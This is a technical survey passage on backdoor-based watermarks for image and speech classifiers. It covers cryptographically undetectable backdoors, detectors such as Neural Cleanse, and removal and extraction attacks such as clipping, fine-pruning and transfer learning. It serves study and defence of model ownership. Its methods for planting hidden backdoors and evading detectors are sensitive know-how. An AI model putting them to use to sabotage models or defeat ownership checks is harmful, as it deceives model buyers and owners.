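According to Li and colleagues, the null embedding confines training to solutions that suit one particular pattern. A pirate's pattern needs different solutions, so the model has to unlearn and relearn its main task. They tried 50 pirate patterns on each of ten watermarked models per task. Accuracy fell from 87–99% to 11–36%, and accuracy on the pirate's watermark reached at most 28% on average. The owner's watermark also disappeared, but by then the model was useless. In one run on handwritten digits, adding a second watermark took about ten times as much training as training a new model with that watermark.

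Part of the damage may simply come from oversized gradients. An input of 2,000 makes the gradients in the first layer thousands of times larger than usual, so a normal training step can ruin the weights. Consistent with this, the digit model kept 91–95% accuracy when the steps were very small. But the pirate's watermark stayed between 13% and 19%, so it was not embedded successfully even when the model remained accurate.

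### The detection tests

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes a model assign every image to one class. It normally considers only ordinary pixel values, so it cannot find a trigger made of values in the thousands. Li and colleagues therefore also built a version that searches between −2,000 and 2,000. The table gives the average anomaly index over ten models of each kind, where an index above 2 suggests a backdoor.

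| Task | Standard, unmarked | Standard, watermarked | Customised, unmarked | Customised, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Faces | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Traffic signs | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Speech | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Human activity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues report that the standard version gave an index below 2 for all watermarked models. The averages were all below 2, but it is doubtful that every individual model was. The ten speech models had a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which would be very odd if none had crossed 2. The unmarked models are a bigger problem for the test, because those for faces and traffic signs averaged 2.0 and 2.1, so the detector was raising false alarms on clean models.

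The customised version flagged 6 of the 60 watermarked models and 11 of the 60 unmarked ones. It also named the wrong class for the watermarked models it flagged. Li and colleagues suspect that the wider range is full of natural backdoors. This is plausible because a single pixel at 2,000 can outweigh the rest of the image. Tiny patches would then exist for many classes, and the owner's would not stand out. Both versions search only for the true embedding. A thief who knew the scheme could instead search for the null embedding, a block of extreme values that does not change the model's predictions, but Li and colleagues report no such search.

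Li and colleagues also tried ABS, a detector that stimulates a model's internal neurons, watches for abnormal outputs, and reconstructs a trigger from any neuron that causes them. It found no backdoors in ten watermarked CIFAR-10 models. The public version of ABS was a finished program that worked only on CIFAR-10, so they asked its developers to run their private code on two traffic-sign models. It found no backdoors in those either.

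Fine-pruning also failed to remove the watermark. Li and colleagues deleted between 10% and 70% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs. Pruning lowered both accuracy and the watermark success rate, but fine-tuning restored both.

A thief might not need any of these tools, because the out-of-bound pixel values make the owner's queries easy to neutralise. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, credits these values with making the watermark more persistent, but the thief's service can clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping leaves genuine photographs unchanged and turns the trigger into a plain black-and-white block that the model never saw in training. Saving the query as an ordinary image file would have the same effect, since the file cannot store a value of 2,000. Li and colleagues do not report a clipping attack.

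The watermark in *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) stays dormant until the owner applies a secret change to the model's weights, so a detector that examines the model beforehand should find no response to any trigger. Fu and Li report strong protection against detection, removal and surrogate models. However, the owner needs white-box access to the suspect model to activate the watermark.

### The argument from the cost of extraction

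Li and colleagues argue that training a surrogate model is hardly worth the effort, rather than claiming that the surrogate inherits the watermark. They tested a watermarked traffic-sign classifier with 96.1% accuracy, which the owner had trained on 39,000 images. The thief sent it unlabelled pictures from one of three sources and trained a surrogate on the outputs.

| Source of the queries | Surrogate's accuracy, 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
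|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general photographs) | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| YouTube Faces | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Random images | 7.6% | 8.0% |

In the paper's experiments, even the best surrogate performed worse than the original and needed two and a half times as many images. In a separate test, the thief had 5,000 real traffic-sign images and generated further queries from them. Reaching 95% accuracy this way took 9.5 times as long as training a model from scratch on labelled data.

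This shows that someone who already has the labelled data should train their own model rather than steal one. But the threat model assumes a thief who lacks that data, so the comparison doesn't apply. The first row of the table is bad news for the owner because a thief with only public photographs and no labels came within about two points of the protected model. The factor of 9.5 also applies to only one attack. Most of that time went into computing the query images, a step that Knockoff Nets skips.

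Above all, a high cost can only make theft less likely, and it gives the owner no evidence once the theft has happened. Li and colleagues report no watermark success rates for their surrogates but describe them as free of the watermark. This is expected, because none of the queries contained a block of extreme values. They name entanglement as a possible remedy and leave it to later work.

### What it would take to be undetectable

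That Neural Cleanse and ABS found nothing says little about the next detector. Cryptographers use a stricter standard, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, applied to neural networks. Let h be a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

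| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. The difference is called the test's advantage. The customised Neural Cleanse flagged 10% of watermarked and 18% of unmarked models, an advantage of 0.08, which with 60 models of each kind could easily be chance. But the definition covers every feasible test, including those that nobody has invented yet, and no experiment can establish that. It takes a proof, and the proof has to assume that some mathematical problem is hard.

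Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two main results. The first applies to any classifier when the detector has only black-box access. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The trainer adds a small circuit that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the input is a trigger, and the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Without the secret signing key, no feasible algorithm can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

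In the 2022 construction, the model itself checks a fresh signature on every input. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the signature only selects a pattern before training. The network then learns to respond to that fixed block of pixels, so anyone who sees the block can copy it.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, turned this into a working watermark. With valid signatures, their models gave the secret answer to all 100 triggers. Without valid signatures, a CIFAR-10 model gave it for 14% of triggers and an ImageNet model for none. They also prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but acknowledge that it doesn't protect against extraction. The proof assumes that the thief leaves the signature circuit alone. However, the circuit sits beside the network and contributes nothing to the main task, so a thief with white-box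 access can delete it.

The second result covers white-box access, where the test may examine the weights and the training data. It applies to much simpler models. In one of them, random Fourier features, a single hidden layer computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

for random vectors gᵢ and random shifts bᵢ. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these cosines, and the sign of the weighted sum decides between two classes. A dishonest trainer draws the "random" numbers so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. All the cosines change sign, and so does the answer. Telling these numbers from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which post-quantum cryptography relies. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial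 neuron, assumes that nobody can efficiently find a hidden cluster of fully connected points in a large random network of links.

The Fourier construction has two flaws as a watermark. First, the secret vector is the same for every input, so an owner who reveals one trigger alongside the original input also reveals the whole secret. Second, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that outsiders can efficiently produce input changes at least as effective as the owner's without knowing the secret. An owner's demonstration would therefore give a judge no evidence of ownership.

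Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa offer a construction that avoids the second flaw and extends to deep networks. The first layer must be a random matrix A that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The owner picks a secret vector z of 1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the output, much as adding a null embedding does not change the answer. To prove ownership, the owner reveals z, and a judge checks with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find such a pair of inputs, even with access to the weights. Even tests with unlimited computing time can barely detect the watermark, since their advantage is at most about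 √(m/n), where A turns n inputs into m numbers. But the guarantee applies only to the model as the owner released it. The theorem does not bound how much a thief can alter the first layer before the proof fails, and there is no reason to expect a surrogate with its own first layer to pass the judge's check.

White-box results also cover the kinds of network used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers. They prove that the backdoor is hard to detect, but only when the backdoored model is compared with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some cases but not others.

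### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A thief who can't tell whether a model has a watermark can still try to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The paper's methods are meant to protect people who buy sabotaged models, but a thief could use them on a stolen one.

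The idea comes from an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. Each attempt relies on three answers from P, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts with new values of u is almost certainly right. The user never needs to know which inputs P gets wrong.

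Suppose a model predicts a number and the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To get the answer for an input x*, the method picks two random points on a straight line through x*, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to x*. If the answers are 7 at distance 2 and 9 at distance 3, the answer at x* is 3. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical random input, on which the model is usually right. They repeat this and take the median. If x* is an owner's trigger, the model never receives it, so the owner gets an ordinary answer.

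The procedure needs no access to the weights and no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input. The basic version multiplies errors by about 20n for inputs with n components. A related method handles polynomials, and another rebuilds an entire clean model when a limited number of simple patterns in the input determine the correct labels, as in a shallow decision tree.

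These guarantees hold whatever the owner has hidden in the model, but they depend on the task. The thief has to know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers have one of these simple forms. Recognising a dog in a photograph is not known to be such a task. The method must also require fewer resources than training a new model. For image classifiers, thieves must rely on attacks such as laundering and WILD, which also skip detection but are not proven to remove the watermark.

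## Entangling the watermark with the main task

A surrogate loses the watermark because the protected model's answers to ordinary inputs carry hardly any trace of it. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) tried to make those answers carry the watermark. Their scheme, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), trains the network to represent trigger inputs much as it represents ordinary inputs of one chosen class. A surrogate that learns to recognise the class should also learn to respond to the triggers.

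### A watermark that vanishes from a toy network

Jia and colleagues first show the problem in a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: the answer should also be 1 whenever x₂ = −1, a value that no ordinary input has. The following network does both:

y = σ( R(x₁) + 2·R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 2 − 1 )

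R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. σ turns any number into a probability, which is above one half when the number is positive. On ordinary inputs, the formula reduces to σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the intended rule. At x₂ = −1, the second term is 0 and the third is −1, which leaves σ(x₁). This is between 0.5 and 0.73, so the network classifies the input as 1 and the watermark works.

A thief now queries this network with ordinary inputs and trains a surrogate of the same shape on the answers. The surrogate computes

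y = σ( 0.96·R(x₁) + 0.54·R(x₂) + 0.54·R(x₂) − 1 )

On ordinary inputs, the surrogate computes σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1), a good copy of the rule. At x₂ = −1, it computes σ(0.96x₁ − 1), which lies between 0.27 and 0.49, so it always outputs the label 0 and the watermark is lost.

The neuron that holds the watermark, R(x₂ + 2), also takes part in every ordinary prediction, but sharing it with the main task was not enough to save the watermark. Many settings of the weights give the same answers for inputs between 0 and 1, and most of them differ from the owner's model at −1. The thief cannot distinguish between these settings from the answers to their queries, so training on those answers does not steer the surrogate towards the owner's weights.

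This is a problem for the argument behind EWE, which is that a thief cannot take the model without the watermark if triggers and ordinary inputs use the same parameters. That should hold for a stolen copy, where pruning the shared neurons would damage the model's performance on both. But a surrogate acquires the watermark only if the answers to ordinary queries somehow reveal it, and experiments are needed to show whether entanglement has that effect.

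In real networks, ordinary training doesn't make the watermark and the main task share neurons. Jia and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and used a small white square as the trigger. Digits with the square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them.

### Pulling the representations together

To increase the overlap, EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, an existing measure of how thoroughly two or more groups of points mix. Let xᵢ be the representation of input i at some layer, and define the closeness of two inputs as

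s(i, j) = exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T )

Closeness is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The temperature T sets how quickly it falls: at a low temperature only the nearest points count, and at a high one distant points matter as well. For N inputs, the loss is

SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log( Σⱼ s(i, j) / Σₖ s(i, k) )

where j runs over the other members of input i's own group and k over all the other inputs. The fraction is the share of input i's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group. Take a trigger with two other triggers and two ordinary images around it. If the ordinary images are far away, the fraction is almost 1 and the trigger adds about 0 to the sum. If all four neighbours are equally close, the fraction is 2/4 and the trigger adds 0.69. If the ordinary images have a closeness of 0.8 and the other triggers only 0.2, the fraction is 0.4/2 and it adds 1.61.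 A high value therefore means that the groups are thoroughly mixed.

In EWE the two groups are the triggers, X_w, and ordinary inputs from the class that the owner wants as the secret answer, X_t. The owner minimises

L = CE − κ · Σₗ SNNL( X_w⁽ˡ⁾, X_t⁽ˡ⁾; T⁽ˡ⁾ )

CE is the usual classification loss, and the sum runs over the network's layers, each with its own temperature. Because of the minus sign, training increases the mixing. With the classification loss alone, the network could recognise triggers by a separate route and attach the right label at the end. The second term penalises that separation with weight κ.

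To make triggers, the owner picks a source class, stamps its images with a small pattern such as a white square, and labels them as the target class. A badly placed pattern can make an innocent model look stolen. For example, a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7, so even an unmarked model will classify it as a 7. EWE calculates how strongly each pixel affects the mixing loss and places the pattern where the effect is greatest. The owner can then adjust the whole image in single large steps of two kinds. One kind makes a separate, clean model less likely to predict the target class, which guards against false claims, and the other makes the trigger easier to entangle. The source images may also come from a different dataset, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

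Training alternates between r batches of ordinary data, with κ at 0, and one batch containing triggers and ordinary images of the target class, with κ above 0. Gradient descent also adjusts the temperatures. On Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, extraction could remove the watermark when r was above 3, and accuracy dropped considerably when r was below 1. Jia and colleagues suggest a trigger set about half the size of the ordinary training set, compared with the 100 images Adi and colleagues needed. With a trigger set that large, training takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

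### What survived extraction

For the main test, Jia and colleagues assumed a well-equipped thief who knows the architecture and has the owner's training inputs but not their labels. The thief uses the protected model to label these inputs, then trains a surrogate on them. The baseline is a watermark trained without entanglement (κ = 0). Jia and colleagues subtracted the success rate of an unmarked model from all the success rates in the table.

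| Task | Accuracy of protected model, baseline / EWE | Watermark in protected model, baseline / EWE | Watermark in surrogate, baseline / EWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% / 98.9% | 100% / 99.9% | 0.3% / 65.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 90.5% / 90.3% | 98.8% / 87.8% | 9.0% / 58.1% |
| Speech Commands (ten spoken words) | 98.1% / 97.5% | 98.7% / 96.5% | 3.6% / 41.7% |
| Fashion MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.6% / 88.3% | 75.6% / 94.2% | 5.7% / 24.6% |
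| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.8% / 85.4% | 19.9% / 25.7% | 7.8% / 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.1% / 53.9% | 8.4% / 67.9% | 8.3% / 21.6% |

On average, 38.39% of the entangled watermark survived in the surrogates, against 5.77% for the baseline. Entanglement helped most on the easy tasks. It lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average, mostly because the ResNet-18 on Fashion MNIST lost 3.3 points. The other five models lost about 0.3 points each.

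ResNet-18 is a deeper network whose blocks add their input directly to their output. Jia and colleagues suspect that these shortcuts carry the differences between triggers and ordinary images past the layers that are supposed to mix the two. They couldn't entangle such networks without hurting accuracy when the triggers were stamped images from the task's own data, so they took the trigger images from other datasets.

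The CIFAR-10 row is odd because networks usually memorise triggers easily, yet the protected model itself reached only 25.74%, and the baseline 19.9%. These figures are what remains after subtracting an unmarked model's match rate, so they fit two explanations. Training may have failed, or the protected model may have matched nearly every trigger while an unmarked model matched most of them too. In the second case the triggers were poor evidence from the start, much like the handwritten 1s labelled "airplane" in Aiken, Kim and Woo's experiments.

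Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner needs fewer than 100 queries to identify even the CIFAR-10 surrogate with 95% confidence, and only 30 when the success rate is above 23%. They assume that an unmarked model matches 10% of the triggers, and they treat 18.74% as the surrogate's raw success rate, although it is a net rate. At a false-claim risk of one in a million instead of 5%, and with the same 10% chance rate, the owner would need about 350 triggers for the average CIFAR-10 surrogate to reach the threshold. The success rate varied by about 12 points between runs, so many surrogates would do worse than average.

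### Pruning, detection and informed thieves

The usual removal tools did poorly against these surrogates. Pruning the least active neurons brought the watermark's success rate below 20% only after accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points, as expected if triggers and ordinary inputs activate the same neurons. Fine-pruning did better, cutting the success rate to around 20% with half of the neurons removed and accuracy intact. That rate is enough for an ownership claim at 95% confidence but weak for anything stricter.

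The fine-pruning test favours the owner, though, because the thief fine-tuned on images that the protected model had labelled, and those labels carry the watermark, as Jia and colleagues point out. In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned an EWE surrogate on a small number of ordinary images, and the watermark's success rate fell from 75% to 16%. The same treatment raised the protected model's rate from 87% to 96%. Entanglement seems to protect a stolen copy from fine-tuning much better than it protects a surrogate, perhaps because the surrogate never went through the training that mixed the representations.

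Neural Cleanse did not detect the watermark. On Fashion MNIST, the anomaly index averaged 1.24 over five runs, under the threshold of 2, compared with 8.84 for the baseline. The patch it recovered didn't resemble the trigger either. Jia and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that sends every class to the target, while an EWE trigger only has to work on one source class. That can't be the whole reason, since the baseline differed from EWE only in the value of κ. Without entanglement, training pulled the source and target classes towards each other, creating the kind of shortcut that Neural Cleanse detects. With entanglement, the distances between classes hardly changed.

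Jia and colleagues also tested thieves who know that the owner used EWE:

- A thief can run the method in reverse and train the surrogate to separate triggers from the target class. They gave this thief every secret except the source and target classes. On Fashion MNIST, the attack reduced the watermark from 49% to 23% when the thief guessed the two classes wrongly and to 6% when the guess was right. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 42%, 30% and 0.1%. Ten classes make 90 possible pairs, and training a surrogate for each would cost more than the theft saves.
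- A thief can add a second watermark. Fine-pruning on data labelled by the protected model then removed the thief's watermark and left the owner's. This is hardly a neutral way to settle a dispute, since the labels come from one of the two parties.
- A thief can screen incoming queries. One standard anomaly detector, applied to the last hidden layer, caught 99.93% of the triggers and cost 7 points of accuracy. Another caught 93% and cost 8.6 points.
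- A thief can retrain the surrogate for a related task. Jia and colleagues moved one from German to American traffic signs. Updating only the last layers left the watermark unaffected. Updating all of them weakened it as the learning rate rose, but the network lost what it had learned from the first task before it lost the watermark. To measure this they put the original output layer back, as Adi and colleagues had done.

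They conclude that a thief cannot escape the watermark without sacrificing the model's usefulness. But the anomaly detector lowers accuracy by only 7 points, from about 90%, and many thieves would accept that loss if the triggers almost certainly stopped producing the watermark response. A thief who learns the actual trigger can remove the watermark completely, and more easily.

### Later measurements disagree

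Other groups have since compared their own schemes with EWE, and they report that CIFAR-10 surrogates retain anywhere from almost none of the watermark to almost all of it. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured EWE before testing a new removal attack, using two extraction attacks that select their queries, MExMI and ActiveThief. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared EWE with a method that simulates the theft during training. They used Knockoff Nets with soft and with hard labels, and a data-free attack in which the thief trains a second network to generate the queries.

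| Measurement | Unmarked model | Protected model | Surrogate | Thief's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | subtracted | 25.7% | 18.7% | owner's training images |
| Wen and colleagues | not reported | 87.4% | 75.4% | not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues, MExMI | 17.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 25,000, mostly from ImageNet |
| Xiao and colleagues, ActiveThief | 17.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 25,000, mostly from ImageNet |
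| Mei and colleagues, soft labels | 0% | 100% | 15.0% | 50,000 of the owner's training images |
| Mei and colleagues, hard labels | 0% | 100% | 0.6% | 50,000 of the owner's training images |
| Mei and colleagues, data-free | 0% | 100% | 87.4% | 20 million synthetic images |

An owner would consider the watermark practically impossible to remove by extraction if they believed Xiao and colleagues, but not worth using if they believed the hard-label result.

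The way of counting explains only a little of the gap. Subtracting the unmarked rate from Xiao and colleagues' figures, as Jia and colleagues did, still leaves about 82%. The architecture does not explain the gap either, because Jia, Xiao and Mei and their colleagues all used ResNet-18 for both models in this comparison. A weak watermark in the protected model may explain part of the low figure in the original paper, but Mei and colleagues started from 100% and still ended at 15%.

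Hard labels are clearly worse for the owner than soft ones, which fits the idea that a surrogate learns the watermark from the finer detail in the protected model's answers. Even with soft labels, Mei and colleagues' result is about 84 points below Xiao and colleagues', so label type cannot be the main cause of the difference.

The queries are a more likely explanation. Mei and colleagues' thief queried the model with the owner's own training images. Xiao and colleagues' thief had only 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, so at least 90% of its 25,000 distinct queries must have come from ImageNet. A network's answers to images outside its task may reveal much more about how it treats unusual inputs, including triggers. The data-free attack supports this, because its invented images raised EWE's success rate from 15% to 87%, and that of Zhang and colleagues' 2018 scheme, which has no entanglement,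 from 1% to 85%. However, the data-free thief also sent 400 times as many queries, so the images may not be the only cause. Xiao and colleagues' queries also did not transfer every watermark. One that blends a faint pattern into images had a success rate of only about 40% in their surrogates, and another's was no higher than in an unmarked model.

The triggers must have differed as well, because Xiao and colleagues' unmarked model put 17.5% of its triggers in the target class, while Mei and colleagues' put none of theirs there. Triggers that look slightly more like the target class are probably easier for a surrogate to inherit. Mei and colleagues showed how much the choice of triggers can matter in a separate test, where they trained a model on pictures from outside the task, all labelled as one class, with neither entanglement nor rehearsal. Soft-label surrogates trained on this model matched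 52% of the triggers, more than three times the figure for EWE under the same attack. Entanglement should have made the watermark survive better, so either those pictures were unusually favourable or the EWE model was poorly entangled.

The second possibility is plausible because each group worked with different code. Mei and colleagues used the toolbox that Lukas and colleagues published with their survey, and Wen and colleagues used someone else's rewrite for another programming library. Xiao and colleagues say they followed the original framework with optimised settings. EWE is sensitive to κ, to the ratio of ordinary to trigger batches and to the pair of classes. On Fashion MNIST, for instance, similar source and target classes gave much more durable watermarks than dissimilar ones. However, Xiao and colleagues' watermark survived best even though their trigger set was only 5% of the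 size of the training data, a tenth of what Jia and colleagues recommend, which should have made it less durable.

Most of the gap between 15% and 99% therefore remains unexplained. Neither paper includes the obvious experiment of attacking one group's protected model with the other group's queries. Results on other datasets fall between these extremes. Xiao and colleagues found only about 60% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Mei and colleagues' soft-label surrogates reached 51% on CIFAR-100 and 44% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. An owner who wants to rely on EWE would have to extract her own model in several ways and measure how much of the watermark survives.

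### Building triggers from the task's own images

EWE can start from foreign images and use the loss to pull their representations into place. Wen and colleagues instead make triggers entirely out of ordinary training images, so that the network has to use features it already needs. They call the result a function-coupled watermark. The owner takes images from two classes, combines them, and labels the combination as a third class. In the direct version, the two pictures sit in opposite corners of a larger white canvas. In the "invisible" version, they lie on top of each other:

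trigger = r · a + (1 − r) · b

where a and b are the two images and r is between 0 and 1. A car blended with a cat might have the secret label "bird". Wen and colleagues argue that an unmarked model is very unlikely to give the owner's label for all such images, which is plausible, since it would more naturally answer "car" or "cat". The triggers make up less than 1% of the training data.

The second technique is random masking. In each training step, the owner switches off a random share p of the weights in the convolutional layers, scales up the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the output at its usual size, and updates only the weights that remain on. This prevents any small group of weights from holding the watermark alone, because any of them may be switched off in the next step. It in effect prunes the network repeatedly during training, so the network learns to work without the weights a thief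 might later delete.

Wen and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Every trigger still worked on all four tasks after the thief fine-tuned the model on 1,000 to 2,000 ordinary images for up to 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the trigger success rate after fine-tuning was 84% for Adi and colleagues' scheme and 89% for Zhang and colleagues' scheme. Deleting the smallest 80% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 model also left the watermark's success rate at 100%. With 90% deleted, the rate was still at least 97%, but accuracy had dropped by over 30 points, so the copy was no longer worth having. Retraining the CIFAR-10 model on ten classes from CIFAR-100 reduced the success rate to 82% for the direct triggers and 87% for the blended ones.

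Much of the watermark's robustness came from masking, which raised its success rate after fine-tuning by about 10 points on average, and by more than 20 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet with direct triggers and 80% of the weights deleted, the success rate was below 20% without masking and above 90% with it. Masking didn't harm accuracy, and on Tiny-ImageNet accuracy rose from 66% to nearly 70%, probably because random masking also makes a network less likely to memorise its training data.

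These numbers are impressive, but the attacks were fairly gentle. Retraining on a new task used a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the REFIT experiments on ordinary trigger images had shown that a thief can remove much more by raising the rate. The scheme also doesn't stop a thief from adding another watermark. When Wen and colleagues tried this, both watermarks worked every time, so the owner would still need a dated commitment.

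Blended triggers are hard to filter out. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on 45,000 examples each of normal images, direct triggers and blended triggers. It recognised all but three of the direct triggers, which are easy to identify by their white areas. It detected 77% of the blended triggers but also misclassified 44% of the normal images as triggers, so a thief who used it would reject nearly half of the normal images that customers submit.

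Wen and colleagues designed the scheme for stolen copies and do not report testing it against extraction. The nearest evidence comes from Mei and colleagues, whose triggers also combine images from two classes under the label of a third. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on these triggers without masking or rehearsal. Surrogates trained on that model's soft labels gave the assigned label for 31% of the triggers, compared with 22% on CIFAR-100.

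## Eleven schemes under one set of attacks

Researchers who propose a watermark usually choose the attacks, the thief's data and the threshold themselves. The conflicting measurements of EWE show how much results can differ when they do. Lukas and colleagues rebuilt eleven schemes in one piece of software and ran the same set of attacks on them. They used CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

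Six of the schemes have come up already: Adi and colleagues' abstract images, Zhang and colleagues' three kinds of trigger, EWE and DAWN. Two more, Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks, use adversarial examples as triggers. The last three, DeepMarks, DeepSigns and a scheme by Uchida and colleagues, are white-box schemes that write a message into the weights or internal activations instead of using a backdoor.

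### The attacks

Lukas and colleagues sorted the attacks into three groups. Input preprocessing alters each query, for example by blurring it or compressing it as a JPEG, without changing the stolen copy. Model modification changes the copy's weights, and includes fine-tuning, pruning, laundering and the penalty on large weights used by Shafieinejad and colleagues. Model extraction trains a surrogate model.

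Transfer learning was a new attack on watermarks. The thief takes a public network that already recognises other pictures, gives it a new output layer, and trains it on the protected model's outputs. Lukas and colleagues started from a network that Google had trained on Open Images, a large photograph collection. They trained only the new layer for 300 batches, then the whole network for five epochs.

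They also designed attacks against particular schemes. "Smooth retraining" queries three cropped or flipped versions of each image and averages the results to dilute DAWN's false answers. Uchida and colleagues' scheme averages the filters of one layer, multiplies the average by a secret matrix, and reads each bit of the message from the sign of one number in the product. "Weight shifting" attacks this scheme by subtracting 1.5 times the average filter from every filter. Apart from some added noise, the new average is −0.5 times the old one, so every bit flips. Fine-tuning then repairs the model's accuracy.

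### When a watermark counts as removed

For each scheme, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys of 100 items each and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They fitted a bell curve to the scores and set the threshold at the 5% level. For Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the threshold was about 58% on both datasets. This is the value expected by chance, since an unmarked model gets half of 100 random bits right on average, and 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.58. For Blackmarks, the threshold was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet.

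The threshold for abstract images on ImageNet was only 0.66%, because a random label has one chance in 1,000 of matching. With 100 triggers, a single match gives a rate of 1%, which exceeds the threshold. An unmarked model gets at least one match almost 10% of the time, so the real rate of false claims is about twice the intended 5%.

To compare schemes with such different thresholds, Lukas and colleagues rescaled the success rates. If x is the raw rate and θ the threshold, their formula amounts to

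S(x) = 1 − (1 − x) / (2 · (1 − θ))

with negative values set to 0. A perfect watermark scores 1 and one exactly at its threshold scores 0.5. If 60% of the triggers work, the score is 0.76 for abstract images on CIFAR-10, where θ is 15%, but 0.61 for noise triggers, where θ is 49%. The scale can mislead at the lower end, since abstract images with no working triggers at all still score 0.41.

An attack succeeded if it brought the score below 0.5 and cost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

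### Choosing the settings as a game

Schemes and attacks have settings, such as a learning rate, and a bad choice can make either side look weak. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for both sides and treated the choice as a zero-sum game. The payoff is the accuracy of the thief's model if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The thief wants a high payoff and the owner a low one. Suppose the owner can embed the watermark at a low or a high learning rate, and the thief can prune lightly or heavily:

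| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Light pruning | 0 | 93 |
| Heavy pruning | 90 | 91 |

If the owner chooses the high rate, the thief prunes lightly and gets a model with 93% accuracy. At the low rate, light pruning fails, so the thief prunes heavily and gets 90%. The owner therefore chooses the low rate. The low rate and heavy pruning form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The watermark still fails, because the thief gets a good model without it. The scheme would count as robust only if one of the columns were all zeros.

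Some tables have no stable pair. If heavy pruning failed at the high learning rate, the owner would respond to heavy pruning by switching to that rate, the thief would then switch to light pruning, and the cycle would continue. Lukas and colleagues avoid this with a formula that lets the thief choose last, which favours the thief. They also assume that both sides know the whole table. A real thief has no trigger set and can't tell which entries are zero, so might fail to pick an attack that succeeds in this test.

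### Which attacks worked

| Attack | Removed on CIFAR-10 | Removed on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the queries | Frontier Stitching | none |
| Penalty on large weights, then fine-tuning | stamped square, abstract images, EWE, Frontier Stitching, Blackmarks | abstract images, DAWN |
| Retraining with a different architecture | all but DAWN | all but EWE, Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks |
| Transfer learning | all but DAWN | all but noise triggers and Blackmarks |
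| Smooth retraining (tried only on DAWN) | DAWN | DAWN |
| Transfer learning with label smoothing | all eleven | all eleven |

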